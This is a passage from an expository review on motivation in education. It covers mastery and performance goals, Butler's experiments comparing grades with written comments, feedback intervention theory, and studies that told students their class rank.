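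These correlations don't show that goals change results, since a good mark may make a student more ambitious. Experiments can test this by assigning people a goal. In a pool of 90 such experiments with 11,247 participants, people with a mastery-approach goal did better on the task than people with a performance-approach goal (d = 0.28) or with no goal (d = 0.21). People with a performance-approach goal did no better than people with no goal.

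The results of the experiments also varied with the wording of the performance goal, but not in the way one would expect from the surveys. Mastery goals had a reliable advantage over the goal of outdoing others (d = 0.26) but not over the goal of looking able, though the difference between the two comparisons could be due to chance. Still, the experiments don't support the idea that trying to beat others improves performance. One possible explanation for the conflict with the surveys is that students in surveys have chosen their own goals, and those who choose to compete may be the ones who do well under competition.

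### Goals and interest

Rawsthorne and Elliot pooled 23 experiments in which people did an enjoyable task with either a performance goal or a mastery goal. People with performance goals spent less free time on the task afterwards (d = −0.17) and said they found it slightly less interesting (d = −0.12).

Most of this drop came from experiments that drew people's attention to the possibility of failure. Compared with mastery goals, performance-avoidance goals reduced free-choice time by 0.46 and reported interest by 0.29, while performance-approach goals reduced each by only 0.04. Some of the avoidance experiments drew attention to failure by telling people they were doing badly, which could reduce interest by itself. But free-choice time fell at least as much, by 0.58, in the three comparisons where only the instructions mentioned failure.

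Feedback at the end also mattered, much as it had for ego-involved people. People with performance goals spent less free time on the task than those with mastery goals when they heard they had done well (−0.26), but there was no reliable difference when they received negative feedback or none (+0.03). Rawsthorne and Elliot therefore advise researchers to treat free-choice time as a measure of interest only when people have heard that they did well.

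The figure of −0.12 for reported interest excludes three experiments by Ruth Butler, one with Nisan, that each found a drop of more than one standard deviation. With them included, the average is −0.36. Excluding them is statistically reasonable because three very similar studies from one researcher would otherwise dominate the result. But some pupils in these experiments received grades, so the −0.12 figure may understate how much a performance goal reduces interest when it comes from a grade.

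### Whether students should pursue both goals

In 1998, Harackiewicz, Barron and Elliot proposed that students might do best with both mastery and performance-approach goals, since each seemed to have a different benefit. In the studies they had in mind, students who wanted to outdo others tended to get higher grades, while students who wanted to learn tended to be more interested in the course. Defenders of the original theory, including Carol Midgley and Jere Brophy, objected that performance-approach goals did real harm and that their benefits were doubtful. In 2005, Brophy urged researchers to move on from performance goals. The fullest reply is the review by Senko and colleagues, who favor pursuing both kinds of goal.

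Brophy argued that questionnaires give students the idea of competing. In three studies where elementary school pupils described their goals in their own words, hardly any mentioned performance goals. Senko and colleagues found six more studies of this kind. The share of students who mentioned a performance goal ranged from 5%, among Dutch university students working in groups, to 82%, in a Swiss university sample. On average, 43% mentioned a performance goal and 36% a mastery goal. Brophy's claim may hold for some young children in some classrooms, but many older students think about outperforming others.

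A more serious objection is that good students may be more willing to compete, and that their ability explains their grades. Senko and colleagues examined 24 studies that had measured students' earlier ability or their confidence. Earlier ability barely correlated with wanting to outdo others (0.10) or with wanting to learn (0.08). In 17 of the 18 studies that adjusted for ability or confidence, students who wanted to outdo others still got better results. This is good evidence that ability doesn't explain the link where it exists, but it doesn't show how often the link exists, because Senko and colleagues picked studies that had already found one.

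They also cite six experiments on the goal of outdoing others. Three found that it improved performance compared with a mastery goal or no goal, and none found that it did harm. Across the larger pool of 90 experiments, however, performance-approach goals had worse results than mastery goals on average.

Nicholls worried instead that students who set out to win would start trying to avoid failure once they did badly. This would matter because performance-avoidance goals are associated with lower interest and worse results. Most students' goals seem too stable for this to happen often. Muis and Edwards found that 4% of students switched from performance-approach to performance-avoidance goals during a course in one study, and none did in the other. But in an introductory psychology course, students who got low exam marks became less concerned with outdoing others and more concerned with not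 doing worse than them. Their wish to learn weakened too, so mastery goals don't fully protect students from discouragement.

Performance goals may also make students worse at working with classmates. In group work, students with mastery goals share ideas freely and tolerate disagreement, while students with performance goals are more guarded and quicker to dismiss weak suggestions. Students with performance goals do seem to welcome strong suggestions, but this may help them more than it helps the group.

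Both sides mostly measure success by grades, which is a problem if the worry is that students chase grades at the expense of learning. Students who want to outdo others are more likely to rely on memorizing, and they tend to get good grades. They may work harder, but they may also be better at giving examiners what they reward. The link with grades also appears in advanced seminars that depend on term papers and participation, where memorizing is less useful, so memorizing can't be the whole explanation. Still, higher grades alone don't show that competitive students learned more.

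Several theorists describe the dispute as one between realists, who study which goals benefit students in schools as they are, and idealists, who want schools to change so that other goals benefit students. If the idealists are right, schools must have some influence over which goals students adopt.

### Whether classrooms give students their goals

A classroom goal structure is the message pupils get in class about what is important. A teacher can signal that rank matters by reading out marks from highest to lowest, or that improvement matters by letting pupils retake a test after correcting their mistakes. Pupils can notice the message without adopting the goal. For example, a boy in a highly competitive Spanish class may just want to learn the language.

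Researchers usually study how classes shape students' goals by asking students what their class emphasizes and what they themselves want, then checking whether the answers match. A match is weak evidence that the class shaped the students' goals, because a student who cares a lot about her rank will notice mentions of rank and may call a class competitive when her classmate finds it relaxed. The evidence is stronger when classmates agree about what their class is like, or when students' goals change after they move to a different class.

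Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the atmosphere themselves. In one experiment, Bereby-Meyer and Kaplan told some children that the idea of a game was to learn from mistakes. They told others that most children had failed to solve it, but that a few had been very good and had the chance to show it. They didn't tell either group which goal to pursue. Across experiments of this kind, people in mastery conditions did not perform reliably better than people in performance conditions. When researchers told people directly which goal to pursue, the advantage of mastery was large (d = 0.62).

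Classroom atmosphere may still matter despite that result. Kozlowski and Bell had predicted that an atmosphere would have weaker effects than a direct instruction, but that the effects might last longer. An hour-long experiment can't test whether six years of ranked marks have a lasting effect. These comparisons also measured how well people did the task, and an atmosphere could change students' goals without changing how well they do. It could also change what they do without changing their goals. Murdock and colleagues, for example, found that students in classes that stressed evaluation were more tolerant of cheating, although students' own performance goals did not predict tolerance.

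### How goals change over the school years

If years of evaluation lead learners to pursue scores, older students should care less about learning and more about results than younger ones do. Jacquelynne Eccles and colleagues proposed a related idea in 1993, stage-environment fit theory, which holds that students lose motivation because schools fit their needs less well as they grow up, especially after the move to middle school. Vsevolod Scherrer and Franzis Preckel drew on this theory and earlier findings to predict that mastery goals would decline during the school years while performance goals held steady or increased.

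A meta-analysis in Scherrer (2019), *Students' Achievement Motivation During the School Career*, tested the prediction by combining 107 studies that followed students over time, between first and thirteenth grade. The table gives the average change from one measurement to a later one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Change | Average time between measurements | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | −0.19 | 1.7 years | 34 |
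| Mastery goals | −0.20 | 1.1 years | 19 |
| Performance-approach goals | −0.14 | 1.1 years | 16 |
| Performance-avoidance goals | −0.19 (not significant) | 1.0 year | 9 |

Students became less interested in their work and less keen to learn, as expected, but they also became less keen to outdo others or look able. They seem to have come to care less about schoolwork in general. If school were replacing their wish to learn with a wish to outdo others, performance-approach goals should have risen as mastery goals fell. None of these measures fell faster after students moved to a new school, when Eccles's theory would predict the biggest drop.

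Two further studies that Scherrer reports support the same conclusion. They followed the mathematics goals of 745 and 1,420 German pupils from fifth grade to seventh or eighth grade, and all the goals they measured declined. Changes in performance-approach goals were either unrelated to changes in interest or went in the same direction. This is evidence against the idea that competition drives out interest, because pupils who became more competitive did not lose more interest than others.

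This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that schooling makes children steadily more competitive. The studies can't establish whether schools contribute to the loss of interest, because they had no comparison group of children outside school. Some of the decline may come with age. Young children may also agree with almost any positive statement about school and become more selective as they grow up.

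The evidence is weaker against the claim that grades make students pursue the score. A sixteen-year-old may stop caring whether he is the best in his class but start caring a great deal about his grade average, because universities will see it. The questionnaires in Scherrer and Preckel's analysis would show only a decline in his performance goals.

The systematic review *Educational Trajectories and Academic Achievement from Primary to Secondary Education* reports that students' goals of learning and improving decline during middle school, while their outcome goals remain stable and predict rising grades. A student who fits this pattern wants good results as much as before, but they make up a larger share of her reasons for working.

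## What grades do that written comments do not

Nearly every student in these surveys gets grades, so the surveys can't show how grades affect students' reasons for working. To find that out, researchers have to grade some pupils and give others something else. Ruth Butler, an education researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, ran the best-known experiments of this kind in the 1980s. Guskey (2019) reports in *Grades Versus Comments* that writers and consultants who urge teachers to give comments without grades still usually cite Butler's 1988 study.

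### Butler's experiments

The first experiment, by Butler and Nisan, involved 261 sixth graders with an average age of about 12. Pupils did two tasks in each of three sessions. In the first task, which mostly rewarded speed, they made as many words as they could from a set of letters. The second task rewarded original thinking, for example by asking for unusual uses for an object. The second session took place two days after the first, and the third followed two hours later.

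The researchers randomly assigned each class one type of feedback, which pupils got after the first and second sessions. Some pupils got a sentence naming one thing they had done well and one they had done less well, such as "You thought of many ideas, but not many unusual ones." Others got a grade between 30 and 100, and the grades in each class followed a bell curve. The rest got their work back with nothing written on it. Before the third session, the experimenters told everyone that they would not evaluate or return the work from that session.

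| | Comments | Grades | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word score, first → third session | 38.7 → 55.5 | 39.8 → 52.6 | 40.0 → 29.5 |
| Ideas score, first → third session | 24.9 → 32.6 | 25.0 → 17.1 | 24.2 → 15.1 |
| Interest at the end, out of 7 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Chose interest as the main reason for their effort | 70.5% | 34.4% | 43.4% |

In Butler and Nisan's experiment, grades worked about as well as comments on the word task, though pupils who got comments found more long words. On the ideas task, grades were no better than no feedback. The researchers asked pupils about their interest only at the end, so the experiment can't show how far it fell.

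Butler (1987), in *Task-Involving and Ego-Involving Properties of Evaluation*, gave 200 fifth and sixth graders with high or low school achievement three sessions of tasks that called for original ideas. Each got comments, grades, standard praise or no feedback. Pupils who got comments were the most interested at the end and did best. Those who got grades or praise were more likely to say they had worked to do better than others or to avoid doing worse. The result for praise suggests that even positive feedback can make pupils think about their standing.

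Butler (1988), in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, assigned twelve classes of fifth and sixth graders to receive comments, grades or both, and used tasks like those in the 1986 experiment. She analyzed the results of 132 pupils, half from the top quarter of their class in language and mathematics and half from the bottom quarter. In the second session, pupils expected to get the same kind of feedback again, and in the third they expected none.

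These are the averages for the three sessions, in order. Interest is out of 7.

| Feedback and school achievement | Interest | Word score | Ideas score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, high | 6.0 → 6.3 → 6.6 | 18.8 → 25.4 → 24.3 | 19.4 → 25.6 → 25.0 |
| Comments, low | 6.1 → 6.2 → 6.5 | 10.1 → 17.9 → 13.5 | 10.3 → 17.6 → 14.3 |
| Grades, high | 6.4 → 5.6 → 4.5 | 19.6 → 25.0 → 16.5 | 19.7 → 16.1 → 14.9 |
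| Grades, low | 6.3 → 3.5 → 4.4 | 9.9 → 12.5 → 8.6 | 10.3 → 12.6 → 8.5 |
| Both, high | 6.4 → 5.7 → 5.0 | 19.6 → 16.8 → 11.8 | 18.7 → 14.4 → 15.0 |
| Both, low | 6.3 → 4.0 → 4.9 | 9.6 → 6.6 → 5.8 | 10.1 → 12.0 → 9.2 |

The second session used slightly different tasks, so its scores are useful mainly for comparing groups.

Comments kept both high and low achievers interested. Low achievers who got grades lost interest immediately. High achievers, who mostly got good grades, stayed fairly interested and did well on the word task as long as they expected another grade. When they no longer expected one, their interest and word scores fell. Their ideas scores suffered even while they expected a grade. In the second session, low achievers who got comments had higher ideas scores than high achievers who got grades.

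In this experiment, adding a personal comment did not make up for the harm a grade did, though many teachers believe it does. Pupils who got both lost about as much interest as those who got only a grade. Their ideas were no better, and they did worse on the word task.

### Why a grade might cancel a comment

Butler explained these results with a distinction from John Nicholls's work. Task-involving evaluation directs a pupil's attention to the work and how to improve it. Ego-involving evaluation makes her think about how able she is and how to show high ability or hide low ability. This closely matches the distinction between mastery and performance goals. A comment about long words is task-involving, while a grade that tells a pupil where she stands in the class is ego-involving. Butler argued that a pupil who gets both thinks mainly about her place in the class and makes little use of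 the comment.

In a 1988 study, Butler asked pupils to write down the feedback they had received on their second set of ideas. Of those who had received only a comment, 84% remembered all of it, while only 45% of those who had received both a grade and a comment remembered any of the comment, though most remembered the grade.

She also checked whether pupils acted on the suggestions. Among pupils advised to find more short words, 87% of those who received only comments did so in the third session, compared with 31% of those who also received a grade. For advice to think of more unusual ideas, the figures were 77% and 20%.

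This is good evidence that pupils paid less attention to a comment when it came with a grade, but weaker evidence that they were comparing themselves with classmates. A child who wants to know how she did may be satisfied with the grade and ignore the comment. The reasons pupils gave for their effort in the 1987 experiment are more direct evidence of comparison.

Neither explanation accounts for the word task. If pupils ignored the comment, they should have done as well as those who got only a grade, which is what Butler had predicted. Instead, high achievers who got both scored about eight points lower in the second session. The design may partly explain this. Butler assigned whole classes, four to each condition, but analyzed the pupils as if she had assigned them individually. A disruptive morning in one or two classes could therefore have looked like an effect of the feedback. The groups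 had almost identical scores in the first session, which rules out a large difference in ability but not a later disruption.

The effects are also very large. In the third session, the difference in interest between pupils who got comments and pupils who got grades was about two standard deviations. A change in ordinary marking is unlikely to have an effect near that size, because these pupils rated a short, unusual task within minutes of doing it, and their interest started high enough to have plenty of room to fall.

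Cognitive evaluation theory also predicts that grades will reduce interest, because they are controlling. Butler thought it explained her results less well, since high achievers stayed interested while they still expected grades. Ryan and Deci (1989), in *Bridging the Research Traditions of Task/Ego Involvement and Intrinsic/Extrinsic Motivation*, objected that her 1987 paper had misrepresented their theory and left out relevant studies. Butler, in *On the Psychological Meaning of Information About Competence*, replied that their criticism reflected how much weight the theory gives to autonomy. Her experiments can't show whether control or comparison reduced interest, because the grades came from an authority and also ranked pupils against one another. A better test would include grades that report only how much of the task a pupil has mastered.

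### Essays and pooled results

Lipnevich and Smith (2008), in *Response to Assessment Feedback*, used a more realistic task: 464 college students wrote an essay and had a chance to revise it. Some students got detailed feedback, which they believed came from either their instructor or a computer, and others got none. Some students in each group also saw a grade for the draft, and some read a statement of praise.

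Students who got detailed feedback improved their essays much more than students who did not, and the feedback worked best without a grade or praise. This supports Butler's claim that grades interfere with comments, in a setting where students had an obvious use for the comments. The interference looks smaller than in her experiment, since detailed feedback still helped a lot overall even though many students also saw a grade.

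An older study conflicts more directly with Butler's. The education magazine Phi Delta Kappan describes a 1958 experiment by Ellis Page in which students who got a standard comment with their score and grade later did better than students who got only a score and grade. Students who got individual comments did better still. Every student got a grade, so Page's result doesn't rule out that comments would have helped more without one. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that adding a comment to a grade is useless.

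*A meta-analysis on the impact of grades and comments on academic motivation* (Koenka, Linnenbrink-Garcia and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies from elementary and secondary schools. Pupils who got grades achieved more than pupils who got no feedback, but were less motivated. Pupils who got grades also achieved less and had less favorable motivation than pupils who got comments.

Some of the effects on motivation were quite small. Koenka and colleagues don't attach much meaning to their overall figure for motivation because it combines different kinds, including some they expected grades to strengthen and others they expected grades to weaken. The results point in the same direction as Butler's, but they are too small to suggest that ordinary grades do as much damage as the ones in her experiments.

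Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias (2025) also report, in *Impact of Displaying Grades Vs. Not Displaying Grades on Academic Performance*, that pupils who got both grades and comments did not perform reliably better than pupils who got only grades. This fits Butler's result better than Page's. However, few of the studies in the review compared grades plus comments with comments alone, the comparison a teacher needs when deciding whether to leave out the grade.

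### Grades that count

The grades in Butler's experiments had no consequences, which could bias the results in either direction. Pupils might care little about a number from a visiting psychology student, or they might work much harder for a grade that affects their future.

*Why Grades Engender Performance-Avoidance Goals* (Pulfrey, Buchs and Butera, 2011) reports three experiments in English lessons at Swiss vocational schools, where most students were in their late teens. Teachers told some classes that an exercise would count toward their semester average, and students then filled in a questionnaire about their goals before starting work.

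In the first experiment, with 115 students, some classes expected a grade and the others did not. Students who expected a grade were more concerned with avoiding a poor performance (5.3 versus 4.6 on a seven-point scale) but no more eager to outdo others (3.0 versus 3.1).

In the second experiment, 122 students expected a grade, a comment or both. Their concern with avoiding a poor performance averaged 5.6 with a grade, 5.9 with both and 5.0 with only a comment. The difference between the two graded groups was not reliable, so adding a comment didn't reduce this concern. Again, the type of feedback had no reliable effect on students' wish to outdo others.

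In the third experiment, 97 students did one exercise, got it back a week later and then answered questions about their goals for a second exercise. Students who had been working for grades, with or without comments, were again more concerned with avoiding failure than those who had not (5.5 against 4.1). They had also said that they did the first exercise less out of interest or personal choice and more out of pressure. Statistically, this difference in motivation accounted for much of the link between grades and concern about failure, as Pulfrey and colleagues had expected. But they did not vary the feeling of pressure independently of grades, so something else about being graded might have caused both the pressure and the concern.

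These experiments improve on Butler's in some ways. The analyses accounted for students being grouped in classes, and the effect appeared in three different samples. The effect also did not depend on how good students thought they were at English or, in the third experiment, on their grades in the subject, which makes it harder to argue that grades are a problem only for weak students.

Pulfrey and colleagues' measure of worry is less satisfactory. It consisted of just two statements, including "My goal in this exercise is to avoid performing poorly." A student might agree because she fears looking stupid, or because a bad mark will lower her average. The second reason is a sensible response to the stakes and requires no comparison with classmates. The researchers also did not collect the results of the exercises, so the experiments can't show whether the worry harmed students' work.

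Koenka (2015), in *Grade Expectations*, came closer to repeating Butler's 1988 experiment with grades that mattered. She randomly assigned 13 mathematics and science classes at a girls' school to get grades, comments, both or no feedback on a high-stakes assessment. The 161 students, in seventh to ninth grade, answered questions before the study, after learning what feedback they would get, and again after receiving it.

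Students who got both a grade and a comment became more interested in the subject and keener to learn when the feedback arrived, but less confident in their ability. Students who got only comments also became more interested. In Butler's experiment, by contrast, pupils who got both had lost interest by the second session. Koenka told Ohio State University she was somewhat surprised that students who got no feedback gained less motivation than those who got both.

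Koenka's students had a strong reason to read the comments, because the assessment mattered and came from their own course. That could explain why adding a grade didn't make the comments less effective. The study is a reason to doubt that Butler's result applies everywhere. But it had only 13 classes, all from one school and split among four conditions, so it is too small to show that grades with comments usually increase interest.

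The experiment by Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias lasted longer. For about two months, 99 students aged 13 to 17 in four history classes in Madrid completed four tasks, and their teachers commented on every one. Two classes saw their grades on the first two tasks but not on the last two, and the other classes did the reverse. The teachers graded everything, and the students knew it. These are the average scores out of 10:

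| Order | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades shown, then hidden | 5.9 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Grades hidden, then shown | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

When the classes switched, students who no longer saw their grades did much better than students who had just started seeing them again. They also reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. By the fourth task, the differences had disappeared.

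Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias (2026), in *Should You Show the Grade?*, conclude that the change, rather than the presence of grades, disrupted students. This is only partly convincing, because hiding the grades was also a change, and scores rose when it happened and stayed up on the next task. A safer conclusion is that hiding grades had a short-lived advantage over showing them, though even that rests on four classes and on tasks that covered different material.

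Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias suggest that grades do more harm on drafts, where students can still use the comments to revise, than on finished work. Lipnevich and Smith's essays support this. But the 2026 article also cites Butler and Nisan, whose pupils never revised anything and never got a grade and a comment together. In Butler's 1988 experiment, grades interfered with comments even though pupils started new tasks each time, but the tasks were so similar that advice about one set was still useful for the next. Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias are starting a larger replication in primary schools, secondary schools and universities.

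### Whether graded pupils want the grade

As with other rewards, a pupil can lose interest in a task without coming to want the grade. Butler's experiments offer some evidence about whether pupils wanted the grades, because those grades were useless.

Butler and Nisan asked pupils which of four reasons had most influenced their effort. Among those who got grades, 34% said it felt important to succeed and 27% said they wanted to avoid a poor result, compared with 17% and 9% of those who got comments. Only 4% of the graded pupils chose the possible effect of their scores on their school grades. So grades made pupils care more about the result, even though hardly any of them expected to gain from it in school. The reward experiments with money could not show this. But a pupil who works to succeed may still value the grade only as a way to get something else, such as proof of her ability or her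 classmates' respect.

The high achievers who got grades in the 1988 experiment fit this account. They stayed fairly interested while they expected another grade and lost interest when they didn't, whereas high achievers who got comments stayed interested throughout. The graded students may have come to see the tasks as a chance to show their ability, which was pointless once nobody was going to grade them. But the drop could also be an ordinary undermining effect.

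When Butler and Nisan asked pupils whether they preferred grades or comments, 21% of those who had received grades chose grades, compared with 48% of those who had received no feedback. If two rounds of grades had made pupils want more of them, the graded group should have chosen grades most often. Many children seem to have wanted a grade mainly when the alternative was not knowing how they had done. However, all of them had already spent years in schools that gave grades, so two days of extra grading could reveal little about how a preference for grades might develop.

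## When feedback lowers performance

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists thought that telling people how they did helped them perform better. Edward Thorndike, who did much of the early experimental work on learning, reasoned that positive feedback rewards correct behavior and negative feedback punishes mistakes, so both should improve performance. R. B. Ammons drew a similar conclusion from fifty years of research in a much-cited 1956 review.

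Early evidence on the effects of feedback was mixed. Thorndike noticed as early as 1913 that school grades can impede learning, and suggested that they work poorly because they compare pupils and give little detail. Ammons described research on a device that showed students at once whether they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. The device usually helped, but Ammons left out a finding that it made students worse at learning Russian vocabulary. The management researchers Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, who recount this history in *Feedback Interventions* (1998), add that Ammons treated the fact that people like feedback as evidence that it improves their performance.

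### An average gain and many losses

Two years earlier, Kluger and DeNisi had pooled 131 studies that compared how well people did a task with and without feedback (*The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, 1996). Across 607 comparisons, feedback improved performance by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, but the people who got feedback did worse in more than a third of them. In *The Power of Feedback* (2007), Hattie and Timperley give an average of 0.38 for 470 comparisons from the same studies, with 32% of the results negative.

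The average can be positive despite so many negative results because the effects vary widely. For example, if feedback raised scores by 1.0 standard deviation in one class and 0.6 in another but lowered them by 0.4 in a third, the average gain would be 0.4, even though the third class would have done better without feedback.

Some of the negative results must be flukes. The comparisons averaged about 40 or 50 observations, so even if feedback improved performance by 0.4 standard deviations everywhere, about one comparison in ten would still appear to show harm. Very small studies would raise that share, but probably not to the roughly one third observed, so some of the feedback probably did make people perform worse.

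Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback about failure was, on average, no less useful than feedback about success, which suggests that bad news alone does not explain why feedback can lower performance.

### How students can respond to a 62

Kluger and DeNisi proposed feedback intervention theory to explain these results. It draws on control theory, in which people use feedback to compare their performance with a goal or standard, and act when the two differ.

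Suppose Leila gets 62 out of 100 on a statistics test. She is 13 points short if she hoped for 75, but 12 points above the pass mark of 50 if she only wanted to pass. She may have both standards in mind, along with her last mark and her friend's 70, but she can't attend to everything at once. According to the theory, feedback changes her behavior by shifting her attention, because only the gaps she pays attention to affect what she does next.

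Leila's attention can go to the details of the task, the task as a whole, or herself. If her paper comes back with a note that she keeps confusing the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A, she will probably think about that detail. If it comes back with only a 62, she learns that she needs to do better on the test, but not how. If the teacher hands out the papers in order of marks and she gets hers near the end, she may wonder whether she is bad at math. Kluger and DeNisi expected feedback to help less as it moved people's attention away from the details of the task and toward themselves.

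Leila can then respond to the 13-point gap in four ways. She can work harder, which Kluger and DeNisi think is more likely if her goal is clear, she is committed to it and she expects to reach it. She can lower her standard and decide that 60 is respectable in statistics. She can reject the feedback, perhaps because the test covered a chapter the class had skipped. Or she can give up and drop the course, so that the 62 no longer matters.

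Neither lowering the standard nor rejecting the feedback teaches her any statistics, though both are sometimes sensible. For example, a test on a skipped chapter is a poor guide to what she knows.

Working harder doesn't always help either, and whether it does depends largely on what she is thinking about. If she is thinking about conditional probability, she can practice the kind of problem she got wrong. If she is thinking about the test as a whole, she may reread all nine chapters and still be just as confused. If she is thinking about herself, she may put in the same hours and do worse, because worrying about her ability makes it harder to concentrate on the problems. She may also be more tempted to drop the course to avoid being judged again.

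However, thinking about oneself can improve performance on easy tasks. Kluger and DeNisi compare this to the effect of having other people in the room, which tends to help on easy tasks and hurt on hard ones. In one experiment, participants had to touch whichever of three lights was farthest from the other two. When an experimenter sat beside them, they moved their finger to the light faster but took slightly longer to start moving. The delay was not statistically significant, but the result suggests the same pressure could speed up the easy part of a task and slow down the thinking.

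If Leila had expected only 50, the 62 would be good news. Kluger found that the further people exceed a standard, the more pleased they are and the more their thoughts drift from the task. He also found that a larger gap from the standard, in either direction, makes people more aroused and makes them think more about the task. Kluger and DeNisi suggest that these reactions may partly cancel out, which could explain why good and bad news had similar effects on average. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't help a teacher predict what Leila will do.

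### Features that helped or hurt

Kluger and DeNisi tested their theory by comparing different kinds of feedback. These are some of the average effects on performance, as Hattie and Timperley report them:

| Feature of the feedback | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the correct answer | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Showed change since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Included praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
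| Discouraged the learner | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Threatened self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Concerned a very complex task | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Came with a difficult goal | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Came from a computer | 0.41 | 0.23 |

In the top row, Kluger and DeNisi compared feedback that supplied the right answer with feedback that did not. Hattie and Timperley instead take the row to mean that feedback works better when it concerns correct answers rather than mistakes.

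The results for praise and for feedback that threatens self-esteem fit the theory. Their average effects were so close to zero that many of the individual results were probably negative. Only discouraging feedback lowered performance on average.

Praise has only a weak effect on performance, which is compatible with the reward experiments, where it increased interest. If a teacher tells Leila that she is gifted, she may enjoy statistics more without getting any better at it.

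Task complexity made the biggest difference. Feedback improved performance by 0.55 standard deviations on simple tasks and hardly at all on very complex ones. This is a problem for schools, because essays and proofs are closer to the complex end. Feedback also worked better on tasks people already knew well, so, as Kluger and DeNisi observe, people new to a task probably need feedback most but benefit least from it.

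These are mostly comparisons between studies, so they should be read with some caution. The studies with threatening feedback may also have used harder tasks, for example. Kluger and DeNisi also used the kind of feedback people got to infer what they paid attention to, assuming, for instance, that praise makes people think about themselves. Hattie and Timperley offer a simpler explanation, that praise does little because it contains so little information about the task. Butler's experiments don't show which explanation is right, because her comments both directed pupils' attention to the task and gave them more information than a grade did.

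Kluger and DeNisi advise giving feedback only with clear goals, because otherwise people may pursue goals the person giving the feedback didn't intend. If Leila's teacher never explains what the test was meant to check, the easiest goal for her to adopt is to score above 62.

### How much the feedback tells the learner

Later research supports the idea that information matters. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) pooled 435 studies from education, with about 61,000 participants. The average effect was 0.55, or 0.48 without 35 extreme results. The most extreme came from a review of music as a reward, which reported effects of more than ten standard deviations.

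Rewards and punishments, which tell learners very little, had an average effect of 0.24. Feedback that told learners whether they were right and gave the correct answer had an effect of 0.46. When feedback also helped them monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation while learning, the effect was 0.99, though that figure comes from only 42 results. A score of 62 alone gives Leila less information than ordinary corrections would, because it doesn't show her which answers she got wrong.

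Wisniewski and colleagues found that feedback improved motivation (effect size 0.33) less than it improved knowledge and test performance (0.51). About a fifth of the effects on motivation were negative, and 86% of those came from rewards or punishments that contained little information. This fits the undermining effect, though their measure of motivation also includes things like persistence and confidence.

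Of all the effects in their analysis, 17% were negative, about half the share in Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 analysis. Feedback may be safer in schools than elsewhere, since many of the studies in the 1996 analysis took place outside classrooms. But about a quarter of the results in the newer analysis came from studies that tested the same learners before and after feedback, with no comparison group. Students usually improve with practice anyway, so such studies will seldom show harm. Their average effect was 0.63, compared with 0.42 in controlled studies.

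Publication bias probably also hides some negative results from Wisniewski and colleagues' review. Effects were larger in journal articles (0.49) than in dissertations (0.36), and statistical signs of missing studies appeared only among the journal articles. Half of the review's results also date from 1985 or earlier. For these reasons, the review is better evidence that informative feedback helps than that harmful feedback is rare.

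*A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) found an average effect of 0.41 across 116 uses of feedback in digital learning. Even telling learners only whether they were right worked better than no feedback. Perhaps people feel less judged by a program than by a teacher, which would also explain why feedback from computers did better in the 1996 analysis.

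### Telling students where they stand

Learning how they compared with their classmates seems to have helped students at a high school in the Basque Country, in northern Spain, which Azmat and Iriberri (2010) studied in *The Importance of Relative Performance Feedback Information*. Feedback intervention theory gives little reason to expect this, because such a comparison contains no information about how to improve and draws students' attention to themselves. In 1990, the school began using new software for its report cards, and for one year the cards showed each student's average grade next to the class average. The school then dropped the class average, mainly because parents and teachers complained.

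Azmat and Iriberri followed 1,313 students at one school between 1986 and 1994. Grades rose by about 5% in the year when students could see the class average. The gain also appeared in an externally marked national exam, so generous marking by teachers can't explain it. But parents had to sign the report cards, so some of the pressure may have come from home.

Azmat and Iriberri considered two explanations for the higher grades. If students had used the comparison to judge their own ability, those near the top should have worked harder and those near the bottom should have become discouraged. If students wanted to be ahead of others, all of them should have worked harder. Grades rose across the whole range, with the largest gains at the top and bottom, which supports the second explanation. But the evidence comes from one school in one year, and the gain was reliable only among first- and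 fourth-year students.

A randomized experiment at a university in Madrid had the opposite result. Azmat, Bagues and colleagues (2019), in *What You Don’t Know…Can’t Hurt You?*, followed about 1,000 students from their second year to their fourth. Every six months, some learned which tenth of their cohort they were in, while the others saw only their own grades. In their second year, students who knew their rank passed 0.4 fewer courses on average than the others, and their grade average fell by about 0.20 standard deviations. They were also more satisfied with their courses in a survey taken before the exams, so Ammons was wrong to treat liking feedback as a sign that it works.

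The drop came from students who had probably underestimated their rank. Azmat and colleagues predicted who these students were using a separate survey, in which the average student placed herself 18 percentiles too low. Students who had probably overestimated their rank did slightly better, but not reliably so. Those who had probably been about right hardly changed.

The researchers' explanation is that students who care about their rank relax when they learn it is higher than they thought. Learning that she was in the top third would give a student who only wanted to understand economics no reason to study less. But the students who relaxed may have cared about rank only because employers and graduate schools use grades to compare applicants. In a laboratory study by Kuhnen and Tymula, people also worked less when they learned they ranked higher than expected and more when they ranked lower,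 though performance improved overall.

Different expectations could explain why the two Spanish studies had different results if most of the high school students had overestimated their rank, but nobody asked them where they thought they ranked. Azmat and colleagues also cite gains in two other studies of students and mixed results in workplaces, so the effect of telling people their rank varies.

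### How long the effects last

Both effects were temporary. At the high school, the gain disappeared once the report cards stopped showing the class average. The university kept telling students their rank until their final year, but many of those who had fallen behind retook the exams they had failed. The two groups ended up with similar grades and were about equally likely to graduate.

Neither study measured whether students came to want rank or grades more. The temporary effects on grades aren't evidence of a lasting change in what students want, but they don't rule one out, since a student can go on wanting to beat her classmates after her school stops telling her how she compares.

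Feedback intervention theory explains how Leila might respond to falling short of 75, but not why she wanted a 75. She might spend the evening after the test wondering whether she is stupid, then become curious about regression again at the next lecture. Many such evenings over twelve years of school might make her care more about marks for their own sake, but to find out, a researcher would have to measure what she wants long after each mark.

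## How a measure comes to replace the goal it stands for

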